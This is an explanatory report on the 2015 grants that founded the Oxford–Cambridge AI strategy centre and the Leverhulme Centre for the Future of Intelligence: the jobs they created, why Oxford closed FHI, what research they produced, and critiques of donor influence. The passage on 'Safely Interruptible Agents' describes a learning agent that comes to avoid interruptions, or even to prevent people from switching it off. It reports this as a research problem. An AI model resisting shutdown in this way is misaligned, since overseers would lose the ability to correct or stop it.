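Only FLI was clearly a sympathetic funder, given Musk's and Tallinn's ties to the applicants. No comparable tie to the Leverhulme Trust, Templeton or the ERC is known. Prior sympathy therefore explains the smallest successful bid much better than the largest.

Sympathetic donors helped with the other bids indirectly. Tallinn's £60,000 covered staff time for writing grant applications and bought part of Ó hÉigeartaigh's time from FHI. The further £24,000 let him move to Cambridge and work on CSER four days a week. People who already cared about existential risk were paying for someone to approach funders who did not. University research offices help with applications, but few new centres have a manager who can spend most of the week looking for money.

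Ó hÉigeartaigh regarded the refused proposals to the European funder and the Arts and Humanities Research Council as good material for later bids, and he expected several foundations to be more open to the subject than the research councils had been. This helps to explain how a tiny organisation could keep entering competitions in which most applicants lose, though not why any particular funder said yes. With enough strong entries, it was likely to win something.

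The best explanation for the FLI award is that the donor already took the danger seriously and the call suited the applicants. For the Leverhulme award, it is that the call was open and the applicants had partners from AI. The main reasons Bostrom won his European grant were that he worked in a recognised discipline and already had a reputation. The Templeton decision is the hardest to explain, because the foundation has published a summary of the project but has not said how it chose it.

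### How philosopher-led were the bids?

Philosophers held all four successful grants. Price was the director named on the Templeton and Leverhulme awards, and Bostrom was the lead applicant to FLI and the ERC. The refused bid had the least philosophical team, with philosophers making up only two of its four principal investigators. Reviewers therefore do not seem to have held a philosopher's leadership against a bid, but only one refused bid has known authors, which is too little evidence to conclude that such leadership helped.

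The label "philosopher-led" is less accurate for the writing of the bids. Ó hÉigeartaigh, a research manager, developed the Leverhulme proposal at CSER, and he told the effective altruists that it was the work of "us at CSER", without singling out Price. He also said that "we" had submitted the European application while he was still on FHI's staff. According to the university's retirement profile of Price, which does not mention Ó hÉigeartaigh, Price led the group that won the £10 million. Both accounts can be true, since a professor may set the direction of a bid, recruit the partners and answer for it while a manager does most of the drafting. There is no record of how the two men divided the work.

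The research also mixed philosophy with other fields. Of the eight publications that Templeton lists under its first grant, three are plainly philosophy: one on how historians explain events, and two on whether people can predict their own choices while still deciding. Others deal with advances in bioengineering and with patents. The grant also supported Price's own work, according to the Berggruen Institute's *Huw Price*. In *Existential risk*, an account of CSER's influence on governments and companies, the University of Cambridge calls the centre's work highly interdisciplinary but says that it draws heavily on philosophy, particularly ethics, political philosophy and the philosophy of science.

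"Philosopher-led" fairly describes who took responsibility for the grants, but not who wrote the applications or did all the research. Much of Price's contribution was recruiting advisers, finding partners and lending the project his standing, rather than philosophy in the ordinary sense. The only regret the university's profile records from his retirement is that the two centres had drawn him away from the Faculty of Philosophy and the subject he had spent his life on.

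## What jobs did the two grants create, and did any become permanent?

Both grants ran for fixed periods, so neither could fund a permanent post. Researchers could get permanent jobs only from the university that housed their centre or from another university that hired them. By late 2026, Cambridge had appointed two people to permanent posts at CFI, and Oxford had closed FHI.

### The first posts

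FLI did not publish a list of the jobs its $1.5 million paid for. Kumar names nine people besides Bostrom who worked on SAIRC's papers and projects in its first year, but several already had jobs. Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg had been at FHI for years, FHI had a separate grant to pay for Toby Ord, and Allan Dafoe was a professor at Yale. FLI's money may have covered part of their time without creating their posts.

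Advertisements are a better guide to new jobs. In December 2015 Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that FHI was hiring AI safety researchers and that CSER would look for a postdoctoral researcher in AI policy in the spring. Both jobs suited SAIRC's work, but he did not say which grant would pay for them, and CSER also had Templeton's money by then. Any job funded only by FLI had to fall between September 2015 and August 2018, and FLI released the money in one-year instalments.

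Ó hÉigeartaigh expected CFI's Leverhulme grant to create about ten postdoctoral posts in several disciplines, at Cambridge, Oxford, Imperial, Berkeley and elsewhere. The founders' first priority was to hire an executive director, who would start in October 2016. Most of the researchers would follow from about April 2017, 16 months after the award. The director's job went to Stephen Cave, who had taken a doctorate in philosophy at Cambridge and then worked as a British diplomat, according to XPRIZE's *Stephen Cave*.

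| Grant | Role | Length | Holder |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLI | Director of SAIRC | The grant ran for up to three years | Nick Bostrom, already director of FHI |
| FLI | Researchers at FHI and probably CSER | Three years at most on this grant | Not published |
| Leverhulme | Academic Director of CFI | 2016 to October 2021 | Huw Price, already a professor |
| Leverhulme | Executive Director of CFI | Planned from October 2016 | Stephen Cave |
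| Leverhulme | About ten postdoctoral researchers | Planned from April 2017, contract lengths not announced | Not published as a list |

Ó hÉigeartaigh hoped that CFI would help to make this a field "in which the best talents can be expected to have lasting careers". The grant would last ten years, and the founders would try to raise longer-lasting funding on top of it.

Ten years of funding for a centre also does not guarantee ten-year jobs. A three-year contract that began in April 2017 would have ended in April 2020, with more than six years of the grant left. A researcher on that contract would have had no more job security at CFI than at any other employer of postdoctoral researchers. CFI did offer a better chance of a second contract, and other universities could see that the subject would last for some time.

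### Spending £10 million or endowing it

The Leverhulme Trust offered only money to spend, not an endowment, which helps to explain how such a large award could leave so few lasting jobs.

The calculation uses the salary for a permanent post that CFI advertised in the winter of 2024–25, £46,485 to £58,596 (University of Cambridge, *Assistant Professor in AI and Ethical Design*). The midpoint is about £52,540. Adding 30 per cent for the employer's national insurance and pension contributions brings the cost to about £68,300 a year. If a university spends 4 per cent of an endowment each year and keeps the rest invested, £10 million provides £400,000 a year. The 30 per cent and the 4 per cent are assumptions, not Cambridge's figures.

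| | £10 million spent over ten years | £10 million endowed |
|---|---|---|
| Money available each year | £1,000,000 | £400,000 |
| Posts at £68,300 each | 14.6 | 5.9 |
| How long the posts last | 10 years | Indefinitely |
| Years of work paid for after 10 years | 146 | 59 |
| Years of work paid for after 25 years | 146 | 146 |
| Years of work paid for after 40 years | 146 | 234 |

The endowment supports 40 per cent as many people at any one time. It takes 25 years to catch up, whatever the salary, because a university that spends 4 per cent of the original sum each year needs that long to spend an amount equal to the whole sum. At 3 per cent, the endowment would support 4.4 posts and take 33 years to catch up. At 5 per cent, it would support 7.3 posts and take 20 years.

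Both columns are generous because they count all the money as salaries, with nothing for administrators, workshops or travel. They also depend on the endowment earning enough to keep up with rising pay, while a fixed £1 million a year buys less research each year. CFI's plan for an executive director and about ten postdoctoral researchers is roughly what the first column would allow after the centre's other costs.

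The Trust's expectations suggest that posts will be short. Times Higher Education's *£100 million investment 'shows confidence' in blue-sky research* (2025) reports that each centre in the Trust's next round, which will again receive up to £10 million, will support about 40 to 50 academics. If 45 people shared 146 years of salary equally, each would have a little over three years. Some will be professors whose universities already pay them, which leaves more for the rest, but few could expect the centre to pay them for the full ten years.

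FLI's grant, worth about £960,000, was too small to create a permanent job. After an overhead of 15 per cent, it would have paid for four people at £68,300 a year each for three years. On these assumptions, one permanent post needs an endowment of about £1.7 million, so the grant would have endowed little more than half a post.

Applicants who thought the work was urgent had good reason to spend the money rather than endow permanent posts. Fourteen researchers in 2017 might do more for a very small field than six who would still have successors in 2060. Spending it meant somebody would have to find new money in ten years.

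### What became of SAIRC

SAIRC's main legacy at Oxford was the Governance of AI Program (GovAI). A passage that FLI later added to Kumar's profile describes it as the primary research programme to have evolved from the centre. GovAI probably grew out of Carrick Flynn's work with Dafoe in 2016 to set up a research group on the global politics of AI. Bostrom and Dafoe co-directed the programme, and its researchers included Jade Leung, who was also a doctoral student in international relations at Oxford.

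GovAI was still small in 2018. Leung said the subject needed far more researchers, and Dafoe expected a much larger research community within two years. He also listed recruitment among the team's unsolved problems.

FLI had set out to found a university research centre, but the programme lasted by later leaving the university. The Decoder lists it, under the name Centre for the Governance of AI, among FHI's independent spin-offs. It therefore outlasted both the grant and FHI, which had housed it. As an independent organisation it could hire without a philosophy faculty's approval, but it had to raise its own money and its jobs were no longer Oxford posts.

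### Why Oxford closed FHI

FHI stayed open for more than five years after FLI's grant ended. According to its closing statement, from 2020 the Faculty of Philosophy, to which it belonged, stopped it from raising money or hiring. In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining staff's contracts, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024, after 19 years.

The statement blames "increasing administrative headwinds" within the faculty. Bostrom also spoke of a "pressure to conform", according to Cherwell, Oxford's student newspaper. Sandberg's final report on the institute, quoted in the Oxford Times, describes a "gradual suffocation by faculty bureaucracy".

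Oxford called the closure a difficult decision, thanked the researchers for an important contribution, and said it expected people elsewhere in the university to continue working in the field, but it did not explain why it had made the decision. The only detailed explanations therefore come from the people who lost their institute, and the faculty may have had complaints that it preferred not to make public.

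Sandberg did accept that FHI had some part in what happened. He compared it to a fish that had found a hole in a coral reef and grown too big for it. He argued that a growing organisation has to adjust its relations with its neighbours as well as its own management. This is not a full admission of fault, but it makes his account more believable than if he had blamed only the faculty.

If FHI's dates are right, a shortage of willing donors was not the immediate cause of its closure, since there would have been no point in freezing fundraising at an institute nobody wanted to fund. The freeze still led to the closure because every grant had an end date. Without new money or staff, FHI could only shrink as contracts ran out.

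Fixed-term contracts also made the institute easy to close. The faculty only had to let them expire, whereas it would have had to reassign people in established posts or make them redundant. FHI's researchers had valued their freedom from teaching, but it meant that few students or courses depended on them. It is not known whether the faculty considered this. It is a plausible reason why the closure disrupted the faculty so little, and Cambridge's experience offers some support for it.

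In early 2023 the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI) still listed Oxford among its partners, but by the winter of 2024–25 its advertisements mentioned only Imperial and Berkeley. Bostrom had led the Oxford branch, so it probably disappeared because his institute closed.

### Cambridge after Price

After retiring from his chair in 2020, Price remained CFI's Academic Director until October 2021 and then continued to chair its strategy group, according to the centre's biography of him. He had already given up the academic directorship of CSER in 2018, according to the University of Bonn's *Prof. Dr. Huw Price*. His chair was in philosophy generally, so Cambridge could refill it without keeping any post for work on AI.

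Cave took over as Academic Director. By then CFI had a manager, a staff and several years of funding left, so it depended less on Price than the bid had. FHI had the same director throughout its existence.

Cambridge also gave the centre a more settled place in the university by bringing CFI, CSER and the Centre for Human-Inspired AI together in a new Institute for Technology and Humanity. Cave was the Institute's first director, according to the BBC's *Cambridge University launches Institute for Technology and Humanity*, and now shares the job with Anna Korhonen, a professor of natural language processing. The Institute belongs to the School of Arts and Humanities, which lists it alongside the faculties of Classics, English and Philosophy.

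Meanwhile CFI had set up two master's degrees. The MSt in AI Ethics and Society, run with the university's Institute of Continuing Education, draws students from a range of professions. The MPhil in the Ethics of AI, Data and Algorithms was new in early 2023, when the centre was also planning a doctoral programme and short courses for executives.

Neither degree brought permanent jobs at first. CFI offered a half-time post directing its teaching, initially for three years. The University of Cambridge's *Assistant Professorship in the policy or law of AI, data and algorithms* then offered a fixed-term post helping to lead the MPhil. The next advertisement, the university's *Assistant Professor (CFI) (Fixed Term)*, offered 12 months of teaching on the MSt.

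The terms improved at the end of 2024:

| Advertised | Post at CFI | Contract |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 | Associate Teaching Professor and Associate Director (Education), half-time | Three years in the first instance |
| During the MPhil's second year | Assistant Professor in AI policy or law | Fixed term |
| Summer 2024 | Assistant Teaching Professor | 12 months in the first instance |
| Winter 2024–25 | Assistant Professor in AI and Ethical Design | Permanent |
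| Winter 2024–25 | Assistant Professor in Social Science of AI | Permanent |
| July 2025 | Assistant Professor in Responsible Machine Learning, shared with Engineering | Permanent |

### The two established posts

Cambridge filled two of the permanent posts in 2025. The Cambridge University Reporter's *Vacancies, appointments, etc* (2025) lists Lucius Caviola (social science) and Dorian Peters (ethical design) as assistant professors from 1 September 2025 "until the retiring age", after five years' probation. Their terms match those of the new assistant professors of chemistry and law in the same notice, and of two new classicists. Cambridge had now committed itself to the ethics of AI as, in Bostrom's example, a faculty commits itself to ancient philosophy.

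The advertisements give teaching as the main reason for the appointments. The ethical design post reflected "student demand for tuition and supervision" and CFI's plan to expand its courses. The new professor would design modules, supervise and examine students, and help with admissions, as well as do research and apply for grants. The University of Cambridge's *Assistant Professorship in Social Science of AI* (2024) listed much the same duties.

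The Leverhulme grant therefore contributed to these posts indirectly. It paid for a centre, the centre developed courses, and the students on those courses gave the university a reason to hire permanent staff. The advertisements do not list the source of the salaries. It is most likely tuition fees, though the university may also have used its general income. Without the grant, the university would probably not have had a centre to run the degrees. If the grant had paid only for research, it might not have led to any permanent jobs.

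For the ethical design post, CFI suggested backgrounds such as design studies, human–computer interaction, information science and cognitive science. For the other post, it would consider any social science. Neither post is in philosophy. The original bid had no social scientist among its leaders, so the posts filled a gap. They also took the centre further from the concerns of 2015, since both advertisements are about AI ethics and society and neither mentions superintelligence or catastrophic risk.

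The notice places both appointments under "Technology and Humanity", the name of the Institute. Because the posts belong to this larger body, they could outlast CFI, the centre that recruited for them, if it runs short of money. The posts are permanent but not fully secure, because both professors must still complete their probation and a university can cut jobs that it funds itself, as Dundee planned to.

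Teaching did not lead to permanent posts everywhere in the Institute. CSER planned a master's degree, an MPhil in Global Risk and Resilience, with a first intake in October 2025. In a University of Cambridge job advert titled *Assistant Professor*, it sought two people to lead the course. The duties and pay were similar to those at CFI, but each contract was for four years. CFI had also started with fixed-term teachers, so CSER may be at an earlier stage. CSER has yet to show that its new course will attract students, whereas CFI could point to rising applications for the MSt.

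CFI may have a third or fourth established post. The University of Cambridge's *University Assistant Professor in Responsible Machine Learning* (2025) advertised the job shared with Engineering, but it is unclear whether anybody took it. The Institute for Technology and Humanity's *Academic staff* lists Christoph Winter as University Assistant Professor of Law and AI. Cambridge uses the same title for Caviola and Peters, but it had earlier advertised a fixed-term law and policy post at CFI, so Winter's title does not show whether his post is established.

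Even four would be a small part of the centre. In 2026 the Institute listed 27 academic staff, 20 of them attached to CFI. Only Caviola and Peters are known to hold appointments there until retirement. Five of the others were assistant research professors, and six were research fellows or associates. Some of them may have secure jobs, but such titles usually go with research grants.

Ó hÉigeartaigh, an associate director and programme director, is one of the 20. More than ten years after he wrote about lasting careers, he was working at the centre he had helped to propose. The terms of his job are not public.

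### Permanent jobs at other universities

Some of CFI's researchers got permanent jobs elsewhere. The centre tells prospective applicants that former staff have gone on to "tenure and other positions" at institutions including Toronto, Glasgow, the London School of Economics and Oxford. It gives no names and does not separate tenured jobs from the rest, so the number who got tenure could be as low as one. The centre also has an incentive to mention successes on a recruitment page and leave out people who gave up academic work.

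These jobs are a real benefit of the grant for the people who got them. A young researcher could spend three years at CFI, publish, and then compete for a post that might otherwise have gone to someone who had stayed with a traditional subject. The grant was meant to make such careers possible, and they can continue at other institutions.

But giving a researcher tenure is different from establishing a post in the subject. If a philosophy department hires a former CFI researcher to teach ethics, it has committed to ethics. When that person retires or changes interests, the department may appoint a specialist in something else. Caviola's and Peters's job titles name the subject, and Cambridge would expect a successor to teach the same courses.

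Caviola and Peters moved in the other direction. They had trained at Oxford and Sydney, and they won posts open to applicants from any university. People who had already worked on the grant were not guaranteed a permanent job at CFI when one was created.

### The end of the ten years

Price dates CFI's launch to October 2016, so ten years of funding would have run out around October 2026. The final payment may have come later, since most of the research posts were not due to start until April 2017. As of early December 2026, there is no public news of an extension of the Leverhulme grant, a replacement on the same scale, or job losses at the centre. The lack of news is hard to interpret because contracts may run past the end of a grant, and a university has little reason to publicise negotiations with a funder or a plan to let posts lapse.

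CFI's leadership in 2026 was partly temporary. The centre needed another executive director while Cave helped to run the Institute, and the University of Cambridge's *Research Professor and Executive Director (Part Time, Temporary Cover) Internal Secondment Opportunity* offered the job for one year from 1 January 2026, at three days a week, with fundraising among the duties. Rachel Adams, the founder of the Global Centre on AI Governance, took it, as the Institute for Technology and Humanity's *Dr Rachel Adams* announced. In 2015 the founders had wanted a "world-class" person for what Ó hÉigeartaigh called a very influential position, so part-time cover looks like a step down, though the immediate reason was Cave's second job and not a lack of money.

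The centre had other income by then. In the winter of 2024–25, the University of Cambridge advertised a post titled *Research Software Engineer (Open Philanthropy)*, which suggests that Open Philanthropy was now paying for work at CFI. Beryl Pong, another of the 20 staff, held a Future Leaders Fellowship from UK Research and Innovation, the national funding agency. The university's fundraising website also has a page for CFI, *The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence*. These sources could keep part of the centre going, but grants for particular people and projects are a poor substitute for £1 million a year that the directors could spend across the whole programme.

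The teaching looks more secure than the research. CFI was still recruiting for its courses after Peters became Director of Education, through the University of Cambridge's *Teaching Associate in AI and Society/Ethics*. Fee-paying students will need teachers even if the Trust's funding ends. Without new core funding, CFI could become a small teaching department whose staff do research only when they have time or can find grants.

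A second Leverhulme award is possible but would be difficult. The Trust has set aside £50 million for five more centres to mark its centenary, on top of the 13 it has already funded. Outline proposals for the 2027 competition are due in June. The University of Glasgow reports that the Trust does not intend to exclude any discipline, so AI is eligible as a subject. CFI's position as an existing centre is more of a problem:

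- Under the one-bid rule, CFI would first have to beat every other group at Cambridge, including those that have never had such a grant.
- The Trust wants approaches that may "establish or reshape a field", as the University of Bath's *Selection process for Leverhulme Centenary Centres* (2026) puts it. That was a natural claim for CFI in 2015 and is harder to make about a centre that has worked on the same subject for ten years.
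- The earlier rule against duplicating work on a similar scale also covered work at other university centres, according to C2D3 and Bournemouth University.

If the Trust keeps the rule on duplication, a bid to continue CFI's research might fail because the centre already exists. A bid from another university might fail for the same reason, even if CFI had lost most of its money. The Trust has not said how it would treat a centre whose grant has ended, and one could fairly argue that a successor replaces the old work instead of duplicating it.

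CFI could also join a bid led by another university, as Bostrom's institute did in 2015. Glasgow expects universities to be able to partner on several bids, though the Trust has not yet published the detailed rules. A partner would get only a share of the £10 million and might have to contribute staff time or other resources. Glasgow warns that earlier Leverhulme centres needed large in-kind contributions from the departments involved.

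Outline proposals are due eight months after the tenth anniversary of CFI's launch, and judging them will take more time. Researchers whose contracts depended on the first grant would need other funding or other jobs in the meantime.

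## What did the grants yield, and what do critics say?

The Oxford–Cambridge centre (SAIRC) had promised its funder that it would develop policies governments and companies could adopt, but the first-year results Kumar lists are mostly preliminary research. The three papers all date from April 2016, seven months after the grant began, so some of the work probably began before the money arrived.

### SAIRC's papers and workshops

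Bostrom's paper, *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, came closest to what the bid had described. Musk, Altman and others had founded the AI laboratory OpenAI in December 2015 and said that it would share its research. Bostrom considered separately whether it was a good idea to share code, scientific results, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals. He expected most of these forms of sharing to be beneficial in the short term. In the longer term, sharing code and science could leave several developers level as they approached very advanced AI, and a developer with no lead can't slow down for safety without falling behind. Sharing safety techniques and goals doesn't have that drawback.

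Bostrom's analysis compares choices open to a laboratory or a government, which is the kind of policy analysis the applicants had offered. It doesn't include a draft rule, and he had no way of testing his conclusions. OpenAI later retreated from openness, partly because of worries about making powerful technology available to anyone, according to Campos and Schiff in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*. Bostrom's analysis would support that decision, but there is no evidence that OpenAI made it because of his work.

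Toby Ord's draft paper compared the development of the atomic bomb with that of AI, covering secrecy, the mobilisation of resources, competition between states, the responsibilities of researchers and legal precedents for controlling a technology. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* had accepted the paper, though it was still a draft when the centre reported. Ord was examining the historical premise that the applicants had stated in a single sentence. His paper could help someone write a policy, but it was not itself a policy.

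The third paper, *Safely Interruptible Agents*, was a technical one by Stuart Armstrong of FHI and Laurent Orseau of Google DeepMind. They considered a robot that gets a larger reward for fetching boxes from outside than for sorting boxes in a warehouse. When it rains, people have to switch the robot off and carry it indoors. The robot may then learn to stay inside, because the interruptions have made going out less rewarding. A more capable machine might learn to prevent people from interrupting it. Armstrong and Orseau mathematically defined a system that learns neither to avoid nor to seek interruptions. They proved that one standard learning method already meets the definition and that another does after a small change.

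According to Kumar, the paper passed peer review at a respected AI conference and attracted hundreds of news articles. By ordinary academic standards it was the centre's most solid result in the first year, but it was also the furthest from the policy work in the bid. If a regulator one day required an off switch, it would need to know that the machine wouldn't resist being turned off. The paper leaves open who should require an off switch and when.

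The two workshops were about policy in a looser sense. The first, in May 2016, covered topics from the technical control of AI to whether countries could develop advanced AI together, as they had built the International Space Station. At the second, researchers used brainstorming exercises to classify risks and discuss international governance and surveillance. Such exercises can expose an obvious flaw in a proposal, but they fall far short of the testing the bid had promised.

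Later work was more substantial. In February 2018 researchers from FHI, CSER and a dozen other institutions published *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which grew out of the Oxford workshop on bad actors a year earlier. One of their recommendations was that AI researchers adopt practices from computer security, such as deciding case by case whether to publish a dangerous result. A month later the governance programme that had evolved from SAIRC published *Deciphering China's AI Dream*, an analysis of China's national AI strategy.

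Jade Leung, one of the programme's researchers, said in 2018 that it did not yet have "sufficiently robust and concrete policy recommendations for the near term". By then the three-year grant was about to end or had just ended. The applicants had promised to "formulate, analyze, and test" policies, but the centre had done a good deal of analysis, a little formulation and hardly any testing. Leung's caution was reasonable, since a bad recommendation could have done more harm than none. Her statement also suggests that the applicants had promised more than anybody could have delivered in three years.

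### CFI's early work

CFI did not plan to hire most of its researchers until 2017, so its early results date mainly from 2018 and 2019. They are more varied than SAIRC's:

- In 2018 Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that talk of an "AI race" between countries was itself dangerous, because it could encourage developers to cut corners and make it harder for rivals to cooperate.
- The same year, CFI and the Royal Society published a report on how films, novels and news stories shape what people expect of AI.
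- In 2019 CFI researchers wrote a research plan for the Nuffield Foundation, a British charity, on the ethics of algorithms and data. They argued that lists of principles such as fairness and privacy were of little use unless somebody worked out what to do when the principles conflicted.
- Also in 2019, researchers at CFI and its partner Imperial College helped run the Animal-AI Olympics, a competition that set computer programs tasks adapted from experiments on animal intelligence.

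CFI's founders had promised the Leverhulme Trust a new field rather than a set of policies, and this work fits that promise fairly well. Literary scholars, philosophers and computer scientists all contributed. It is less clear whether the result was a new field or several existing ones sharing a centre. Except for the work on the AI race, the four projects also have little to do with the "long-term impacts" that the Trust's director had singled out.

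### Open Philanthropy's review

Open Philanthropy reviewed the whole FLI round after eighteen months. It had always regarded the competition mainly as a way to help a new field grow, and had warned in 2015 that it didn't expect to be able to judge the projects' success with confidence. The main risk it saw was that the research would be useless.

FLI reported 43 peer-reviewed papers and 87 workshops from its grantees. This is little more than one paper for each of the 37 projects, though research often takes longer than eighteen months to publish. The second figure is weaker evidence because it includes workshops that the grantees only attended. Open Philanthropy cited both numbers as a rough sign of how many researchers had met ideas about AI safety, and gave its opinion of the projects in groups:

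| Projects | Open Philanthropy's view |
|---|---|
| 4 | Particularly likely to help the field grow |
| 9 others | Promising enough that it might have funded them itself, and unlikely to have happened without FLI |
| 6 on policy and strategy | Some were likely to have happened anyway, and it would probably not have funded any of them itself |
| 8 by people or organisations in effective altruism | Somewhat likely to have pursued similar work anyway |
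| 2 on training in careful reasoning | Likely to be valuable, and it had since funded both groups itself |

If the groups don't overlap, they cover 29 projects and leave eight unjudged. Open Philanthropy had low confidence in its judgements of the first three groups, and it mostly avoided naming projects because it feared damaging reputations unfairly. Even if it counted SAIRC under effective altruism rather than policy, it would have much the same doubt, that the researchers might have done similar work without the grant.

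That doubt is plausible for Bostrom, Armstrong and Ord, who already had jobs at FHI and had chosen their subjects long before 2015. It is less plausible for a joint programme with Cambridge or for new researchers, whom FHI would have needed other money to hire. FHI would very likely have found that money, because it later received more than $14 million from Open Philanthropy, over nine times what FLI gave the centre. So although Open Philanthropy was unenthusiastic about the policy projects in 2017, it still supported Bostrom's institute. In 2015 it had also named Owain Evans's project at FHI, on machines that learn what people value, as one of several promising approaches.

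Open Philanthropy found the clearest benefits outside the funded projects. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which FLI had thought unlikely to fund this kind of research, issued a call for proposals with some wording similar to FLI's. An NSF official had contacted Stuart Russell, partly because of the open letter from Puerto Rico, and Russell had argued for that wording. Open Philanthropy was not sure the grants had played any part. In this case, the conference and letter may have achieved as much as several million dollars in research grants, at a far lower cost.

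### Donors and the research agenda

The sharpest criticism of how donors shaped the field came from inside the two institutes behind SAIRC. Carla Zoe Cremer worked at FHI and Luke Kemp at CSER. Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, agreed that research on human extinction was important, but objected to what they called the "techno-utopian approach", which they traced to Bostrom's early papers. They describe its reasoning in three steps:

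1. A future with the most advanced technology possible could contain an enormous amount of value, much of it in the lives of enhanced or digital beings.
2. Failing to reach that future would be an existential catastrophe.
3. People therefore have an overwhelming duty to prevent such a failure.

On this view, a billion years of sustainable and fair human life without major technological progress would count as an existential catastrophe, as would extinction in a nuclear war. Cremer and Kemp thought few people would accept this. They cited a survey in which less than a quarter of philosophers favoured consequentialism, the family of theories that judge actions by their results. The approach depends on a narrower theory within that family. They said it was risky to build a whole field on an unpopular view, though they did not say that such a view must be false.

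They linked this outlook to the field's funding, citing Musk's gift to FLI, Tallinn's part in founding CSER and Open Philanthropy's grants, and noted that rich donors often also held advisory positions. They called the field "decidedly elitist" because its researchers and funders came from a small and powerful part of society and were trying to influence decisions that affect everyone. They wanted a wider range of people to do the research, and ordinary citizens to judge its policy recommendations in deliberative assemblies.

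Cremer went further in a forum post about the paper's reception, also called *Democratising Risk*. She wrote that a few wealthy donors and their advisers dictated how the field developed, which was "bad epistemics at best and corruption at worst". Some senior researchers had tried to stop the paper's publication, largely because they feared it would offend funders. She and Kemp did not know whether that fear was justified.

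Several funders replied under the post. One said the paper would not count against its authors or their institutions in any decision he made. Another wrote that whoever had predicted a hostile reaction "didn't speak for Open Philanthropy". Two offered to pay for more criticism. These replies are evidence against deliberate retaliation, but they do not fully answer Cremer, because researchers who fear losing a grant may keep quiet even if no funder would punish them. Another commenter thought the paper relied more on assertion than argument, and complained that it ignored the difficulty of including future generations in a democratic process. That omission is serious because the proposal concerns risks that fall largely on people who can't yet vote.

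The history also complicates the claim that donors set the agenda. In 2002 and 2003, Bostrom published the ideas that Cremer and Kemp criticise, before FHI existed and more than a decade before Musk's gift. The donors seem to have chosen a view they already found convincing rather than told researchers what to think. That can still narrow a field, since researchers with other views are less likely to be hired. Funding also became more concentrated after 2015. Campos and Schiff call that year a turning point because of Musk's gift, and report that Open Philanthropy, whose influence they find difficult to overstate, had made $330 million in grants on AI risk by 2023.

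The criticism applies much better to SAIRC than to CFI. FLI's donor and several of its advisers had ties to the applicants, and FLI assumed in its call for proposals that the danger was real. The Leverhulme Trust had no stake in AI and chose CFI over proposals on unrelated subjects. Such an award is close to the diverse funding Cremer asked for. A citizens' assembly might have been less likely to make such an award, since most of its members in 2015 would never have heard of AI safety.

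The field did not exclude this criticism. Cremer and Kemp (2024) republished *Democratising Risk* as the second chapter of *An Anthology of Global Risk*, edited by SJ Beard of CSER and Tom Hobson.

### A closed research community

Shazeda Ahmed, a technology policy researcher, and her colleagues at Princeton studied how people in AI safety produce and spread knowledge. The abstract for one of Ahmed's talks, published by Princeton's technology policy centre, CITP, lists four activities: forecasting, safety research, prize competitions, and building a community through careers advice and web forums. The researchers argued that these activities sustain a single community that fuses moral convictions with claims to knowledge. Outsiders therefore need to understand the community before they can evaluate what it says about AI.

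In *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, an episode of the philosophy podcast Overthink, Ahmed said the community was still small when her team began work in 2022, but very well funded by philanthropies and technology billionaires. She said members read the same few books, including *Superintelligence*, posted research on web forums without peer review, and quickly built on one another's posts. They also had their own charities, think tanks and polling organisations, whose results reached journalists and politicians. Ahmed didn't think they had corrupted these institutions, since other groups had long used them in the same way. She was more struck by how fragile universities and companies were when they "so quickly fell for this hype".

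The 2015 grants do not fit this argument well. FLI gave most of its money to university researchers, and outside experts reviewed their proposals. All 43 papers had passed peer review. The Leverhulme award put philosophers, computer scientists and social scientists in a centre that had to satisfy an ordinary academic funder and, later, fee-paying students. Both grants were attempts to move the subject into universities, where people who did not share the community's assumptions could examine it.

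Peer review is not a perfect remedy either. Ahmed and her colleagues published their study in a special issue of *First Monday*. *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024) quotes the issue's editors, who argued that a small group of industrialists limits what researchers can say in mainstream computer science publications. If they are right, a paper on AI safety could pass review in computer science without getting the scrutiny that Ahmed wanted.

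Her description fits what happened afterwards rather better. SAIRC's main programme left Oxford and became an independent organisation, and much other safety research developed in companies and charities. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, an article from late 2025, describes a field in which a small circle of people fund, train, employ and sometimes live with one another, and warns that groupthink can pass for truth there. It reports that Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, had given more than $205 million for work on advanced AI since January 2024. Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder, which makes the article's criticism of the field's donors more credible.

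Transformer also reports why the researchers worked this way. David Krueger of the University of Montreal said that most academics considered the subject "very fringe" until quite recently, so people who took it seriously had to build their own institutions. Universities could not afford the computing power needed to train leading models. Peer review took months in a field that changed within weeks, and researchers who expected superhuman AI within a few years saw little point in waiting. These are good reasons for speed, but they don't make the results more reliable, and researchers who warn the public of disaster need people outside the field to trust their findings.

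The charge of uniformity is weaker than the charge of insularity. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), a series of interviews with 17 specialists, found them more divided than an outsider might expect. Campos and Schiff describe lasting disputes over whether safety-minded companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic reduce the danger or speed it up. Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI remains controversial among people who share the funder's concerns. A common source of money has evidently not produced agreement on what to do. But most of these disputes are about how to prevent a catastrophe, and people who doubt that one is likely have less of a voice in them.

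### Distant risks and present harms

The third criticism is that concern about future catastrophe displaced concern about harm that AI already does. Ahmed pointed out that researchers had spent years studying hiring software that favours men from elite universities and face recognition that leads police to arrest the wrong person. In her account, speculation about machines killing everyone then took over the headlines and politicians' attention. A *Nature* editorial in June 2023, "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", made a similar complaint.

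Huw Price, who had led the Leverhulme bid, replied to this kind of argument in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023). He appealed to a basic principle of risk management that the worse a possible disaster would be, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. Someone who wants to dismiss the risk of extinction from AI therefore has to show that it is extremely improbable, not merely speculative or far off. This is a good argument against ignoring the risk, but it does not settle whether studying it took time and money from other problems.

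Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings of catastrophe make people care less about existing problems. In three online experiments, they showed different accounts of AI's risks to more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, according to DIZH, a Zurich research network. Participants remained highly concerned about current problems even after reading dramatic warnings. Hoes concluded, in a statement from the University of Zurich, that discussing long-term risks does not automatically reduce alertness to present ones.

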